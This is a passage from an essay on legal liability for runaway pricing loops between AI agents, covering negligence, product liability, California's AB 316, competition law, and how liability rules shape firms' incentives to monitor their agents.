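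A claimant in negligence must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The final statement discusses an exception called material contribution. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI. Both carelessly release the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant also meets the ordinary test for causation, as each bookseller would. The exception matters more in a market of a hundred sellers, where no single seller's withdrawal would have stopped the loop.

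However, Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that material contribution applies only where there are several wrongdoers. If all hundred sellers took reasonable care, none of them is a wrongdoer. A court would then have to decide what reasonable care includes. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. This argument is less persuasive for pricing loops, which have been public knowledge since 2011. Even if a seller could hardly have predicted its rival's multiplier, it could easily have foreseen that a rule with no ceiling might one day produce an absurd price.

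The type of loss may be a greater obstacle. English courts generally do not award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant. US courts have similar rules. Most losses from a pricing or trading loop are financial. The library, for example, probably could not recover its $1,000 even if both booksellers had been careless.

An operator is also unlikely to be vicariously liable in the way an employer is for its staff. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that an AI tool has no legal personality, so it can't commit a wrong for which its user would be liable. Contracts can fill some of these gaps between firms that deal with each other, but not between strangers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the taskforce left open how such contracts would interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several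 AI agents are involved.

No court appears to have ruled on a runaway loop between AI agents. The nearest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A technical fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off its usual supply of orders. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price, because its programmer had set an extreme price for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked mainly at what the programmer knew and intended. Under that approach, a programmer who wrote a rule innocently would not be treated as knowingly exploiting a mistake, however strange the results, which would favour both booksellers.

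### Product liability and the autonomy defence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that producers will be strictly liable for defects, even if they were not at fault, including defects that arise from learning after release. If the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective.

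When judging a product's safety, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with it, including through interconnection. A claimant could therefore argue that pricing software without a ceiling is defective because it will interact with other pricing software, even if it seems sound on its own. No court has yet decided whether a competitor's agent counts as something "used together" with one's own. If several producers are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them.

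Most loops fall outside the directive anyway, because it covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim. A family could claim if a loop between home energy agents burned out its appliances, but the library could not claim for its loss. The directive also applies only to those who make or supply a product, which excludes a bookseller that merely uses pricing software. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove against users as well, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

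Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This addresses Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer. The Dutch data protection authority had already reached a similar position without a special law. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the data protection authority rejected the argument.

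Operators in a loop would seldom need that excuse. The California law still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. One seller among a hundred in a market could accept full responsibility for its own agent and still argue that the loop would have run without it. The law may not cover the fly book's pricing, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a rule that multiplies a price by 1.270589 arguably infers nothing.

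### Competition law without an agreement

The main US and EU prohibitions on price-fixing require an agreement or some other form of coordination, so they may not cover software that pushes up prices without one. A firm is normally allowed to watch its rivals' public prices and respond independently. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. A federal appeals court held that the licences did not in themselves restrain trade.

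An operator's responsibility could depend on what it knows. In *Eturas*, a 2016 case, a booking platform had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. By analogy, an operator that discovers its agent and a rival's are keeping prices high, and leaves its agent running, might look more like a participant than one that never checked, though no court has extended *Eturas* that far.

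The FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie comes closest to testing the law. The FTC brought it under a ban on unfair methods of competition that applies even without an agreement. If the claim succeeds at trial, US authorities will have a way to challenge a firm that deliberately exploits rivals' automatic reactions. The booksellers would still be unlikely targets because they exploited nothing and made no money.

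### Whether anyone can have a duty to notice

It seems unfair to blame people for missing something they had no way to see. Reed and colleagues endorse the view that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control. In a loop, different parties often have these, since each operator controls an agent while the venue, if anyone, sees the pattern. An operator may also be unable to see its contribution to the warning signs in its own data. By the earlier calculation, a seller that watched one of its 99 rivals would need 40,000 observations to detect a reaction at all.

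Still, sellers can reasonably have a duty to notice problems in their own records. Each bookseller could have seen that its textbook was priced higher than a house without knowing about the loop. In a blog post about the episode, Druett (2011) guessed that joke reviews on the book's page had alerted someone. In Thompson's view, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and the booksellers' ignorance looks negligent.

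Whoever has access to the data should have the duty to notice the loop itself. Lawmakers could require each operator to keep records and make whoever can combine them responsible for watching for loops. Reid and colleagues describe a way this might work, in which the participants share a system of agent identities and each signs the record of its own agents' actions so that others can check that nobody has altered it. The signature commits the operator to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that version is true.

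Good records won't always show who is responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes tracing a failure through the promises that define each agent's behaviour, but acknowledges that the chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end. In the fly book's loop, an investigator would have found that both agents followed their rules exactly, so neither had broken a promise.

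Liability can also give firms a reason not to monitor their agents. Reed and colleagues warn that minimal monitoring "permits plausible ignorance claims", while thorough monitoring produces the evidence a regulator needs to punish the firm. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of being in a loop that causes $10 million of harm. Monitoring would stop half of these loops in time and detect the rest too late. The table shows the damages the firm can expect to pay each year, before the cost of monitoring.

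| Legal rule | Firm doesn't monitor | Firm monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance is a complete excuse | $0 | $50,000 |
| The firm pays whether or not it knew | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Monitoring costs the firm $50,000 a year under the first rule and saves it $50,000 a year under the second. Removing the excuse therefore turns liability from a reason not to monitor into a reason to monitor. The EU's presumption of a defect when a producer withholds evidence is a partial version of the second rule. But a firm that must pay regardless may still hide what it finds, because disclosure helps claimants identify the firm. Regulators can offset this by being more lenient with firms that come forward, as the UK's data protection authority says it is.

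The second rule also weakens as the market grows. If a hundred firms split the damages equally, and one firm's monitoring could still prevent half of the loops, that firm would save only $500 a year, which wouldn't pay for much monitoring. A venue liable for the whole loss would still save $50,000 a year.
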